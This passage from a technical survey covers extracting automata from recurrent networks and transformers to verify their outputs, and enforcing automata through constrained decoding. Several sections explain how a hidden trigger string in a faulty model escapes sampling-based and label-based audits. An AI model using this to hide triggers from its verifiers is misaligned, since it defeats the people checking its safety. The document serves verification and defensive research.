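The PAC guarantee cannot rule out a rare prompt that triggers a forbidden output. The faulty copy of the toy model, for example, also admits k whenever the prefix begins with one particular string of twenty tokens. If the analyst samples long prefixes uniformly, the chance that any of 11,537 samples begins with this string is about one in 300,000. L\* will therefore almost certainly return the three-state automaton of the correct toy. The product and the emptiness check would then appear to prove that the model never generates k directly after k, although the faulty copy does so after the trigger string.

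The PAC guarantee still holds in this case. The automaton is wrong on fewer than one in three billion strings from the distribution, far below the permitted one in a thousand. An ε small enough to cover the trigger would require about 40 billion samples for the tenth query, and trying all 3.5 billion strings of twenty tokens would take less computation.

Sampling realistic prompts instead of uniformly random ones makes it easier to find triggers that resemble ordinary text, but not the odd prompts an attacker might use.

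### Learning from recorded examples

An outside auditor may have only a log of past prompts and outputs, with no way to try new prompts. Such a log may be of little use for learning an automaton, even if the model behaves like a small one. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, prove that an efficient algorithm for learning DFAs from random examples could break RSA, a widely used encryption method.

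With RSA, anyone can encrypt a message using a public key, but decrypting it requires a private key. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt messages of their own and collect as many examples as they like, each pairing an encrypted message with the last binary digit of the original. Someone with the private key can compute this digit with a fairly small logical formula, if each example also includes certain powers of the encrypted message. If the eavesdropper could learn the formula from the examples, they could predict the digit for new messages, and an earlier result shows that this is enough to recover whole messages. Another earlier result reduces learning such formulas to learning DFAs.

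The result applies even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing and can predict with any efficient program instead of a DFA. Kearns and Valiant point out that L\* avoids the problem by using membership queries. Random examples can replace its equivalence queries, but L\* must still choose strings and run the model on them.

### Conformance testing

Sampling assumes no knowledge of the model. But if the analyst knows an upper limit on the number of states in the true automaton, a finite set of tests can settle an equivalence query exactly. The W-method is the classic way to construct such a set. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes its basic guarantee that if a system passes all the tests and has no more states than the hypothesis, the two give the same outputs on all of the infinitely many inputs.

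To allow for k extra states, the W-method uses tests with three parts, which Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024) describe in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*:

1. a string that leads to some state of the hypothesis,
2. any sequence of up to k + 1 letters,
3. an ending that helps to tell the hypothesis's states apart.

If the real system has at most k extra states, the first part and up to k letters of the second are enough to reach all its states. One more letter tests every transition from those states, and the endings check where each transition leads.

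The second part makes the method slow. With GPT-2's vocabulary and k = 2, it includes every sequence of three tokens, so the analyst needs more than 1.27 × 10^14 tests, which would take about 4,000 years at a thousand tests per second. Two extra states are also very few. The faulty toy has about 22 more states than the three-state hypothesis, so the second part of a complete set of tests would alone contain about 94 billion sequences of 23 tokens. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) reports that, in general, the number of tests grows polynomially with the size of the hypothesis but exponentially with the number of extra states.

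These tests sometimes cover more systems than the basic guarantee does. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) proves that two variants of the W-method also work for some systems whose number of extra states is exponential in k. The paper calls conformance testing the main bottleneck in applications of model learning.

Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of tests by leaving out inputs that seem irrelevant. In one example, two of a coffee machine's four inputs never change the state of the hypothesis. Leaving these two out of the middle part of each test reduces the number of tests from 112 to 12. The smaller set is complete only if the omitted inputs really don't matter, which an analyst cannot check from outside the system. Their software therefore switches between several reduced sets and favours those that have already found counterexamples. This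 let them learn models of large industrial systems that earlier methods could not handle.

Leaving out tokens when analyzing a language model would assume that no trigger contains them, but a trigger may well consist of tokens that seem irrelevant. The analyst also has no useful limit on the number of states. A recurrent network's number format implies a limit, but it is astronomically large, and a transformer's memory grows with the prefix.

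### Comparing hidden states

If the model is a recurrent network, the analyst can also look at its memory, a vector of fixed length. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* uses these vectors to search for counterexamples, with a method Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav first presented in 2018. They divide the space of memory vectors into regions and build a second automaton with one state per region. They find the transitions from a region by taking a single vector in it and running the network for one more letter.

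The search then follows the hypothesis and this second automaton in parallel. Suppose two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis. Some ending distinguishes the two states, so the software runs the network on both strings with that ending added. If the network and the hypothesis classify either extended string differently, that string is a counterexample for L\*. Otherwise, the region contains vectors from which the same ending produces different outputs, and the software splits the region.

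The method accepts the hypothesis once the two automata agree. Weiss and colleagues note that this agreement does not guarantee that either automaton matches the network. The transitions from each region come from only one of its vectors, and other vectors in the region may behave differently.

Their own experiments show that the method can easily accept a wrong automaton. It normally starts with an aggressive split into many regions and tries a few given or random strings before accepting a hypothesis. Without these two precautions, it usually accepted its first hypothesis. For networks that had perfectly learned five-state languages over three letters, the resulting automata agreed with the network on only about 64% of test strings, compared with 100% when the precautions were used.

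The method is better at finding errors than at ruling them out. One LSTM was trained to recognize simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. But it also accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @ sign. The method found each of these in less than four seconds, while random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds except one address supplied at the start.

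The difference was similar for networks that had learned to recognize balanced brackets mixed with letters. Random strings over 28 symbols seldom contain properly nested brackets. In 400 seconds, sampling found only two counterexamples for a GRU, and the resulting hypotheses described brackets nested at most two deep. The hidden-state search reached a nesting depth of eight and then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

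When a network makes many small mistakes, L\* tries to reproduce them all. Weiss and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned ten-state languages imperfectly. After 1,000 seconds, the hypotheses had 728 to 830 states on average but agreed with the networks on only 81% to 90% of strings. The software spent most of this time filling in the observation table, and finding counterexamples was comparatively quick.

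They also applied the method to small recurrent language models, with a decoding rule that admits every token above a fixed probability. One model was trained on correctly nested strings with three kinds of brackets. The first 24 hypotheses grew to 26 states and mostly described increasingly deep nesting. The next one had 47 states because of irregularities in the model, which could, for example, generate `[([a]])`, where the outer square bracket closes before the round one. Drawing counterexamples from the model's own distribution worked less well. The first counterexample was 57 tokens long, and L\* did not finish another hypothesis within the time limit.

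A transformer has no fixed-length memory vector, so this comparison does not apply to it directly. Sampling and conformance testing only require running the model.

### Checking a claim while learning

An analyst who wants to check one claim may not need an accurate automaton for the whole model. Khmelnitsky and colleagues' method, property-directed verification, combines L\* with the check. The analyst supplies a DFA for the strings that the network is allowed to accept. Whenever L\* produces a hypothesis, the software uses the product and the emptiness check to look for a string that the hypothesis accepts but the analyst's DFA rejects.

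If there is such a string, the software runs the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the claim is false. If the network rejects it, the string is a counterexample to the hypothesis, and L\* continues. Counterexample-guided refinement replays alarms in the same way.

If the hypothesis accepts no forbidden string, it satisfies the claim. The software then uses random sampling to test whether the hypothesis is an over-approximation, meaning that it accepts every string the network accepts. A violation reported by this method is certain, because the network itself has accepted a forbidden string. A clean result has only a PAC guarantee, since sampling can miss strings.

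One test used seven recurrent networks that recognized chains of contacts between people, for tracing infections, with an average accuracy of 99%. The user's DFA allowed only chains in which each person had met the next at some time. The method found a violation in every network in an average of 0.41 seconds, and each violating chain had only two people. Sampling was about as fast, but its violations had an average length of 13, which makes it harder to see what went wrong.

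A larger test compared the method with plain sampling and with learning an automaton first and checking it afterwards. It used 138 pairs of a random LSTM and a random claim, with a ten-minute limit on each run.

| Method | Average time | Average length of violations | Violations found | Average number of membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 92 s | 111 | 122 | 286,063 |
| Learning first, then checking | 444 s | 7 | 30 | 3,701,916 |
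| Property-directed verification | 21 s | 11 | 109 | 28,318 |

The automaton can also turn one violation into many. One LSTM wrongly accepted abcee, and the letters abce formed a loop in the automaton. When Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated this loop up to 100 times, the network accepted every resulting string. For 81 of the 109 errors, they found loops that produced more than 20 violations.

Plain sampling found violations in 122 cases. Property-directed verification, the faster method, found them in 109, so it missed violations in at least 13 cases. The likely reason is that it used fewer samples. With the published settings, it could report no violation after about 16,600 samples without a counterexample, whereas plain sampling would continue for up to 16.6 million if time allowed.

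## What extraction from trained transformers has shown

All the networks in these tests of L\* were recurrent. Several groups have since extracted automata from transformers with L\* or similar methods. Most of these transformers were tiny, but the largest was a language model with 7 billion parameters.

### Labels for every prefix

Bhattamishra and colleagues adapted L\* to learn a language model's truncated support, the set of strings it can generate under its decoding rule. To answer a membership query, their software runs the model on every prefix of the string and checks whether the decoding rule allows each step.

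A model generates only strings in its own support, and these alone can't show that a hypothesis allows too much. If the support contains exactly the strings of 1s, a hypothesis that accepts every binary string is wrong, but it accepts everything the model generates. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore label every prefix of each generated string with whether the model may stop there and which tokens are admissible next. In the example, 0 is labeled inadmissible after the prefix 11, which refutes the hypothesis. The researchers prove that such labels are always enough to tell a wrong DFA from the right one, as long as the support isn't empty.

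The algorithm generates a number of labelled strings, builds a hypothesis as L\* does, and compares it with the labels. It can turn any disagreement into an ordinary counterexample:

- If the disagreement is about whether the model may stop after a prefix, that prefix is the counterexample.
- If the hypothesis allows a token that the model doesn't, the software adds the token to the prefix and looks for an ending that the hypothesis accepts. In the example, 110 would do.
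- If the model allows a token that the hypothesis doesn't, the software gives the model the prefix with that token added and lets it finish the string. The hypothesis rejects the result.

As in L\*, each counterexample adds at least one state. The algorithm stops when the hypothesis agrees with every label.

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove a PAC guarantee for regular supports. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final automaton makes an error on at most a fraction ε of the strings the model generates. One wrong label at any prefix makes the whole string count as an error, so the measure is strict. The running time is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the length of the longest generated string.

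The guarantee combines the usual bound for random sampling, (1 − ε)^m for m strings, with a count of automata. There are at most 2ⁿ · n^(sn+1) DFAs with n states and s symbols, so it is enough to generate

m = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + n ln 2 + (sn + 1) ln n)

strings. For 86 states, 8 symbols and ε = δ = 0.01, this is about 313,000 strings. The experiments used at most 1,000, for which the formula gives no useful bound on an automaton of this size. The evidence for the larger automata is therefore their measured accuracy, not the theorem.

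### Secrets that labels do not reveal

Labels that show which next digits can lead to an accepted string make some secrets easy to find. If a language contains only one string of n binary digits, finding it takes about n queries with labels and up to 2ⁿ − 1 without them. The labels at the empty prefix reveal the first digit, a query that starts with that digit reveals the second, and so on.

Labels don't help if the language consists of all binary strings with a secret ending. Either digit can come next after any prefix, because the secret ending could still follow. There are about 10^12 possible endings of 40 binary digits, and a query with a string of length k rules out at most k of them. A hidden trigger in a prompt poses a similar problem, because if a model behaves normally until the trigger appears, the labels at other prefixes may contain no hint of it.

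Learning from random examples also remains hard. Any hard-to-learn language of N-digit binary strings can be turned into a language of strings one digit longer, which accepts a string if its last digit is 1 or if the original language contains its first N digits. Before the last position, both digits are always possible next, so the labels carry no information. At the last position, the labels show only whether the original language contains the first N digits, because 0 is possible exactly when it does. An efficient learner for labelled examples could therefore learn the original language from ordinary examples, and Kearns and Valiant showed that such a learner could break RSA.

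### Small transformers

For their main experiments, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained 8-layer transformers on 11 regular languages whose smallest DFAs have 2 to 86 states. They used min-p decoding with a threshold of 0.05 and generated strings of up to 80 symbols. Four of the languages consist of correctly nested brackets with a depth limit. The table shows the average number of states the algorithm found for these over ten runs.

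| Kinds of brackets | Maximum depth | States in the correct DFA | Found with 10 strings | Found with 100 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 32 | 21.0 | 32.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 41 | 32.5 | 41.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 86 | 37.4 | 85.6 |

Ordinary L\* did not recover the correct DFA for any of the three bracket languages on which it was also tried, even with 1,000 strings. About 99.5% of its examples were strings that the model could generate, so it had few examples of strings that the model excludes.

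The method is also good at finding mistakes. One transformer was trained on parity, the set of strings with an odd number of 1s, and all 1,000 strings it generated were correct. But the automaton extracted from the labels on these strings, in less than ten seconds, had 26 states instead of 2. The software then combined this automaton with the correct DFA and searched for strings on which they differ. It found 1,000 in 16 seconds, and the transformer itself was wrong on 987 of them. For example, it could generate a string with two 1s separated by nine 0s.

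A transformer that had imperfectly learned two kinds of brackets nested two deep gave an automaton with 189 states instead of 8. It could generate strings with an extra closing bracket at the end. Longer training removed such errors from the bracket models.

Like L\*, the algorithm never finds more states than the smallest correct DFA has, so if it finds 189 states, any DFA that describes the support exactly must have at least 189. A safety guarantee requires the opposite kind of bound, showing that the model does nothing beyond what the automaton describes.

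The algorithm becomes very slow at around 1,000 states. With poorly trained models, it sometimes had not finished after a day. Its table has an entry for every combination of a state, a distinguishing ending and a token. With 1,000 states, 1,000 endings and GPT-2's vocabulary, the table would have about 50 billion entries.

### Models with 1 and 7 billion parameters

Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested two language models from Meta that process text as bytes, which avoids different token splits. They gave each model a prompt that described a regular language and gave examples. They restricted generation to the language's two symbols and a line break, which marked the end of the string. They extracted each automaton from 100 strings, using top-p decoding with p = 0.9, and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

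| Language in the prompt | States in its DFA | 1B model: states found | 1B model: accuracy | 7B model: states found | 7B model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 repeated | 3 | 10 | 100% | 3 | 100% |
| no 000 | 4 | 7 | 99.5% | 35 | 99.6% |
| 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 5 | 61 | 99.8% | 128 | 96.4% |
| odd number of 1s | 2 | 31 | 99.2% | 39 | 98.1% |
| one kind of bracket, at most 4 deep | 6 | 53 | 94.0% | 99 | 97.8% |

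Accuracy here means how well the automaton predicts the model's labels, not how well the model follows the prompt. The second language is the closest to a real safety rule, since it forbids any string containing 000. For each model, the researchers took the 500 shortest strings on which the automaton and the rule disagreed. The model itself mislabelled more than 99% of them, either accepting a string with 000 or rejecting one without it.

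The results depend on the decoding rule. When asked for repetitions of 10, the smaller model differed from the correct language on two strings at p = 0.9 and more than 500 at p = 0.95, according to its automaton.

Extraction failed with two kinds of brackets nested up to four deep. Fewer than 30% of the 7B model's strings were correct, and the algorithm found more than 1,000 states without matching all the labels. A partial automaton with 384 states predicted the labels correctly for about 64% of test strings.

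At 99.6% accuracy, the automaton mislabeled about four of the 1,000 test strings. Any of these errors could hide a forbidden output. The figure also applies only to one prompt and two allowed symbols, so it describes a small part of what the model can do.

### Prompts that the model would never write

Even a perfect automaton for the truncated support would not give a guarantee over all prompts. The support contains only strings that the model can generate from an empty or fixed prompt, but a user can type a prefix that the model would never generate.

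For example, suppose a faulty copy of the toy model also admits k after any prefix that ends in kk. Starting from an empty prompt, it can never generate kk, so it has the same support as the correct toy model. But if a user types kk, the faulty copy can generate another k, which violates the claim that it never generates k directly after k.

To cover such prompts, the analyst must learn guard languages over all prefixes, including those the model would not generate. Strings the model generates are then no longer a suitable test set, and the PAC guarantee needs a different distribution of prompts.

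Training may leave a transformer's behaviour largely undetermined on prefixes that cannot lead to an accepted string. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) trained small transformers only on strings that belong to a language. For the language of strings that contain only 1s, the extracted automaton lacked the state that should reject any string with a 0. The automaton matched the transformer on every tested position, so the fault was in what the transformer had learned. They saw no such problem with languages in which every prefix can still lead to an accepted string, because the training strings then cover the different states.

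### Using the transformer's internal vectors

Adriaensen and Maene extract Moore machines, which are DFAs whose states carry an output label instead of just "accept" or "reject". A label can list the symbols that may come next, for instance. They look for counterexamples with the method of Weiss and colleagues, which compares the hypothesis with a second automaton built from regions of the network's internal vectors. For a transformer, they use the vector just before the final output step.

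Because this vector does not determine the next one, the software runs the transformer on the whole extended string to find each transition. As with recurrent networks, agreement between the two automata does not prove that either is correct.

The transformers had one layer and vectors of only 16 numbers. They learned from strings of 32 symbols, and the tests used strings of 100. For five of the seven languages, the software recovered the target machine in all three runs, taking at most 0.3 seconds per run.

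On parity, extraction returned the correct two-state machine in two of the three runs and hit the 30-second limit in the other. However, the transformers had not learned parity for long strings. Over the last ten positions of the test strings, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only 49.6% of the time on average, about as often as random guesses would. The search had stopped after finding no disagreement on the short strings it tried.

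The accuracy measure can also hide errors. For brackets nested at most two deep, the extracted machine agreed with the transformer on essentially all of the last ten positions, but they first disagreed after only about 45 symbols on average. Many long strings probably break the nesting rule, after which the correct answer never changes.

### Imitating a transformer with a recurrent network

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, extract a DFA from a transformer indirectly, using a recurrent network trained to imitate it. They first train a BERT-type transformer to decide whether strings belong to a regular language. They then train the recurrent network to give the same answers and to end with a memory vector close to the transformer's final vector. They extract the DFA from the recurrent network with the method of Weiss and colleagues.

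Of the 16 languages they tested, the DFA agreed with BERT on 100% of strings for eight. The table shows some of the results.

| Strings to accept | BERT is correct | Recurrent network agrees with BERT | DFA agrees with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| no 000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| brackets nested at most 4 deep | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| even numbers of both 0s and 1s | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| binary multiples of 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
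| parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

Where BERT had not learned the language, the DFAs had around 30 states, although fewer than 10 are typically enough for these languages. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT memorized common patterns instead of learning the rule. Some of the extra states may instead come from the recurrent network's own errors.

Adriaensen and Maene object that the DFA describes the recurrent network that imitates the transformer, not the transformer itself. This matters for any guarantee because the recurrent network answers all the queries during extraction. If BERT accepts a forbidden string and the recurrent network rejects it, L\* cannot detect the discrepancy.

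The parity result shows how hard such agreement figures can be to interpret. The DFA agreed with BERT almost perfectly, even though it came from a network that agreed with BERT only half the time. BERT may have given nearly every string the same answer. It would then be right on about half of a balanced dataset, and a DFA with a single state could match nearly all of its answers.

### The TAYSIR competition

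*TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a spring 2023 contest to replace trained networks with simpler models. The 21 networks that counted towards the contest came from a pool of more than 10,000. Eleven classified strings, and ten were language models. The organizers left out networks that their own simple extraction method could already match. More than 40 teams registered, but only seven submitted a model.

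Only two of the networks were transformers. One was a classifier with a single layer, vectors of 12 numbers and an alphabet of 64 symbols. The other was a language model with eight layers, vectors of 256 numbers and an alphabet of 33 symbols.

The winning team, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, treated each network as a black box, used L\* or a related algorithm, and replaced equivalence queries with tests (*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, 2023). For the transformer classifier, they found a DFA with just two states.

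Their results for recurrent networks depended heavily on the tests. For one network, they found an 18-state DFA with an error rate of 0.0002% on the competition's hidden data. Stronger tests then revealed many counterexamples, and the automaton grew substantially. For another network, an 8-state DFA scored 100% in the competition, but stronger tests showed that it was not exact and led to a DFA with 10 states.

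The language models return probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Muškardin and colleagues sorted the observed values into groups of equal size and replaced each value with its group's average. With 20 groups, the transformer's automaton had 1,412 states and a mean squared error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.00035. That is small on a scale from 0 to 1 but can be much larger than the probability of a rare string. Averaging can also give an impossible output the same value as a very unlikely one.

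The competition's website, TAYSIR's *Transformers+RNN*, offers the networks and data for download and lists the Neural-Checker team in second place. Garat, Iturbide and colleagues describe that team's entry, which learned ordinary and probabilistic automata with PAC tests.

### Probabilistic automata

In a probabilistic automaton, each state has a probability for every possible next token. *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of L\* that learns such automata exactly whenever a deterministic one exists. But a trained network's probabilities usually differ a little from one prefix to the next, so an exact learner would keep adding states.

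*A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) lets the user choose which differences between next-token distributions matter. For example, the user can divide probabilities into intervals and ignore differences within an interval, or compare only which r tokens are most likely. Under top-k decoding with k = r and no ties, those r tokens are exactly the admissible ones, so this second choice preserves the information needed for a guarantee about top-k decoding.

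Ignoring more detail in the probabilities makes the automata smaller. Mayr and colleagues tested this on an LSTM trained on six-letter DNA sequences. The automaton had 811 states with ten probability intervals, 299 when they compared only how the letters ranked by probability, and 79 when they compared only the most likely letter.

The equivalence test for these automata drew its strings from the network's 1,400 training sequences, so it could not find a counterexample outside them. DNA has only four letters, so there are 5,461 strings of up to six letters. Testing all of them would be quick and would give a worst-case guarantee for these lengths.

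Every extraction run on an LSTM trained on computer logs with 30 symbols reached the 10,000-second time limit. An automaton for the three most likely symbols had 1,616 states and was wrong on 23% of 1,000 test logs. An automaton for the six most likely symbols was wrong on 66%.

Mayr and colleagues also tried extraction on two transformers trained on malicious web requests, one with about 27,000 parameters and the other with about 6.5 million. The alphabet had 256 characters. Both transformers predicted the next character with over 97% accuracy, but extraction from either one still gave large errors after 12,000 seconds.

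Comparing the two transformers was much easier. The researchers spent up to 60 seconds looking for prefixes after which the models differ in their most likely next character. The models already differed at the empty prefix, and this one difference proves that they are not equivalent under greedy decoding. Proving that two models are equivalent would again require a true equivalence query.

### Automata with registers

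A DFA needs many states to remember a token from a large vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a DFA that checks whether the first and last tokens of a string are the same needs 100,515 states. A register automaton can store the first token in a register and compare later tokens with it, so it needs only a few states.

In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use register automata for sequences of numbers, such as share prices. One of their example automata recognizes a rising market by checking that each peak is higher than the previous peak, and each low higher than the previous low. It stores the latest peak, the latest low and the previous price in three registers.

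One method learns a register automaton from a neural network's outputs and then checks whether small changes to a sequence can change the automaton's output. The check is exact and covers changed sequences that are longer or shorter than the original, with no fixed limit on length. It takes polynomial time for a fixed number of registers, but the time grows exponentially with the number of registers.

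If the check finds a change to the sequence that alters the automaton's answer, the software tries the changed sequence on the network. If the network's answer changes too, this proves that the network is not robust to that change. Otherwise, the software uses the sequence to improve the automaton.

If the procedure ends by accepting the automaton, the result for the network is only statistical. Hong and colleagues give a PAC guarantee that, on sequences drawn from a chosen distribution, the automaton usually agrees with the network and its answers are usually stable. The exact check covers every sequence near a given one, but only for the automaton, so the network may still behave differently on a nearby sequence that nobody sampled.

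### What the equivalence tests guarantee

The table compares the experiments on transformers and adds the register automata, whose learning method works for any network that classifies sequences.

| Work | Model | Alphabet | States found | Equivalence test | Guarantee for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | 8-layer transformers | 2 to 8 symbols | 2 to 189 | labels on up to 1,000 generated strings | PAC, if the support is regular and the sample is large enough |
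| Bhattamishra and colleagues | language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters | 2 allowed symbols and a line break | 3 to 128 | labels on 100 generated strings | measured accuracy for one prompt per language |
| Adriaensen and Maene | one-layer transformers | 2 symbols | 2 to 4 where the target was recovered | regions of internal vectors | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-type transformers | mostly 2 symbols | up to about 30 | regions of the imitator's memory | none |
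| Muškardin and colleagues | one-layer and eight-layer transformers | 64 and 33 symbols | 2 and 1,412 | chosen test strings | measured error only |
| Mayr and colleagues | two character-level transformers | 256 characters | no accurate automaton | random strings from the training data | proof that the two models differ |
| Hong and colleagues | any sequence classifier | numbers | depends on the task | random sequences | PAC |

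None of these methods bounds a transformer's output on every string. As with recurrent networks, they can prove that a violation exists but cannot prove that none does.

Trying every string would settle the question for short inputs. A small transformer could quickly process all of the roughly 2 million binary strings of up to 20 symbols. But there are about 2.4 × 10^24 binary strings of up to 80 symbols, the maximum length in the experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues.

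For longer strings, an analyst could treat the extracted automaton as a guess and try to prove it from the model's weights. The proof would have to show, for each state, that the model admits only the tokens the automaton allows after every prefix leading to that state. The 35-state automaton for "no 000" has three possible next symbols, counting the line break, so there would be at most 105 claims to prove, one per state and symbol. But each claim can cover infinitely many prefixes, and current numerical bounds are far too loose to prove such claims.

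## Enforcing an automaton on the output during generation

A developer can force a model's output to stay within an automaton's language instead of proving that it will. In this method, called constrained decoding, software runs the automaton alongside the model and, before choosing each token, removes every token that would take the output outside that language. The guarantee covers all prompts and models of any size, but it applies only to rules that an automaton can express and only while the software is running.

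### The algorithm

Suppose that the output must be a date such as 2026-12-05, with a year from 2000 to 2099. This regular expression describes the format:

```
20[0-9][0-9]-(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])
```

The algorithm has five steps, of which the first three happen before generation:

1. Compile the regular expression into a DFA over characters.
2. Lift the DFA to the model's vocabulary by running the characters of every token from every state.
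3. Drop every state from which no sequence of tokens leads to a final state.
4. Before each choice, set the probability of every token without a remaining transition to zero. Allow the end symbol only in a final state.
5. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total, choose a token and move to the next state.

The DFA for dates has 14 states, plus one for strings that have already broken the format. The table shows the effect of six tokens at three points in the month. A dash means the token would break the format.

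| Written so far | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 1- | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026- | 2026-0 | 2026-1 | – | 2026-12 | – | – |
| 2026-0 | – | 2026-01 | 2026-03 | – | 2026-01- | – |
| 2026-1 | 2026-10 | 2026-11 | – | – | 2026-11- | – |

Suppose that after "2026-" the model gives "May" a probability of 50%, "0" 20%, "3" and "1-" 10% each, and "1" and "12" 5% each. The mask leaves only "0", "1" and "12", whose probabilities total 30%. Dividing each probability by this total gives two thirds for "0" and one sixth each for "1" and "12".

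Step 3 has to come after step 2 because lifting can create dead ends. If no token in the vocabulary began with a hyphen, the model could write hyphens only as part of tokens like "1-". It then couldn't continue from "2026-12", although the character DFA can. Step 3 would drop that state, and the mask would no longer allow "12" after "2026-".

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, store the allowed tokens for each state in an index, so the software doesn't have to test the whole vocabulary at every step. With GPT-2's vocabulary, storing one bit per token takes about 6 kilobytes per state. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, convert the DFA over characters into one over tokens by combining it with a transducer that reads tokens and writes their characters. They use standard automata software, which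 compiled constraints about 7,000 times faster than Willard and Louf's tool, Outlines.

The same algorithm can ban a string. The analyst takes the DFA that detects the string and makes every state final except "found", which step 3 then drops. Formats with unlimited nesting, such as general JSON (a common data format), require a pushdown automaton instead. But Koo and colleagues point out that JSON that follows a particular schema (a list of the required fields and their types) is usually regular, because the schema limits the nesting.

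### Proof by induction

The proof shows that after any number of output tokens, the automaton is in a state that step 3 kept.

- Before the first token, the automaton is in its initial state. Step 3 keeps this state unless the vocabulary cannot write any allowed string, in which case the software should refuse to start.
- If the automaton is in a kept state after n tokens, the mask allows only tokens that lead to kept states. The automaton is therefore in a kept state after n + 1 tokens too.

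The mask allows the end symbol only in final states, so every finished output is in the allowed language. Every unfinished output is the beginning of an allowed string. Generation also never gets stuck, because every kept state is final or has a transition to another kept state. Alpay and Senturk prove the same result for context-free grammars in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026).

The proof does not depend on the prompt, the weights, the number format or the chip. Rounding may change which allowed token the software chooses, but it cannot make the software choose a removed token.

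The automaton over-approximates what the masked model can generate, so an analyst can use it in the product and the emptiness check. For example, the faulty copy of the toy model admits k after k if the prefix begins with a secret string of twenty tokens. A two-state automaton that remembers whether the last token was k can block every such k without anyone having to find the secret string. It must also read the prompt, since the prompt may end in k.

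### Conditions on the software

The software has to apply the mask before any decoding rule that excludes tokens. If greedy decoding first picked "May" in the example, the mask would then exclude the only remaining token. Searching for an output that satisfies both the decoding rule and the automaton can also take a very long time. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers strings of D binary digits with an even number of 1s. Its artificial model always generates a last digit that makes the number of 1s odd, except after one secret string of D − 1 digits. Any algorithm that searches for a string with an even number of 1s that the model can produce needs a number of queries exponential in D. Masking first avoids this search by excluding the last digit that would make the number of 1s odd, even if the model would have generated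 it.

A length limit can cut an output off in the middle. This is harmless for a rule like "never contains this string", since every beginning of an allowed output is also allowed, but it can break a rule that requires a complete date. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes a stricter mask, which allows a token only if the automaton can still accept within the number of tokens left. Without such a check, the guarantee covers only outputs that finish. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that its guarantee does not include termination.

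The software must also apply the mask everywhere a token can enter the output. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens at once and a larger model checks them, which saves time. Koo and colleagues warn that if the software masks only the small model, the larger one may replace a rejected token with a forbidden one.

Agents that call tools mix free text with structured commands. XGrammar-2, which Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) built for such agents, lets the model write free text until it produces a tag that opens a tool call, then enforces that tool's format. The guarantee covers the tool call but not the text around it. To ban a string everywhere, the developer would have to run a second automaton over the whole output.

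### Errors in real implementations

According to *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), a correct mask allows a token t after the partial output x exactly when some string y makes xty an allowed output. It allows the end symbol exactly when x itself is an allowed output. Allowing too few tokens rules out valid answers, and allowing too many breaks the guarantee.

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested for both kinds of error with the official test suite for JSON schemas, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar, the predecessor of XGrammar-2, failed to block some invalid output in 38 categories, compared with 8 for Outlines, 7 for Llama.cpp and 1 for Guidance. XGrammar accepted nearly every schema, whereas the other three often refused to compile one. For a guarantee, refusing a schema is much better than accepting it without fully enforcing it, because a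 refusal shows the developer that there is no protection.

A proof about the code gives stronger assurance than tests. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, used the proof checker Lean to verify GreatGramma, an algorithm that enforces grammars. They proved that it allows exactly the tokens that can still lead to a valid output, and allows the end symbol exactly when the output is complete.

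While writing the proof, Bhat and colleagues found a bug in the published algorithm. To let the model return an empty output, the algorithm allowed the end symbol in the automaton's start state. But some automata return to their start state later. The automaton for (ab)\*a does so after ab, so the algorithm would let the model stop at ab, which is not a valid string. They fixed this by adding a separate start state that the automaton never re-enters.

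Their theorem requires every character to be a token in its own right and the grammar to have a separator, such as a line break, that can go between any two elements without changing the meaning. Their JSON example meets these conditions, but Python and YAML may not, because whitespace carries meaning in both. The developer also has to supply an automaton that describes the intended format, since the proof starts from it.

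### Speed and answer quality

Geng and colleagues measured the cost on about 10,000 real schemas, using a model with 8 billion parameters. These are the median times for schemas of medium size:

| Software | Time to compile the schema | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | 16.7 ms |
| Guidance | 0.01 s | 7.6 ms |
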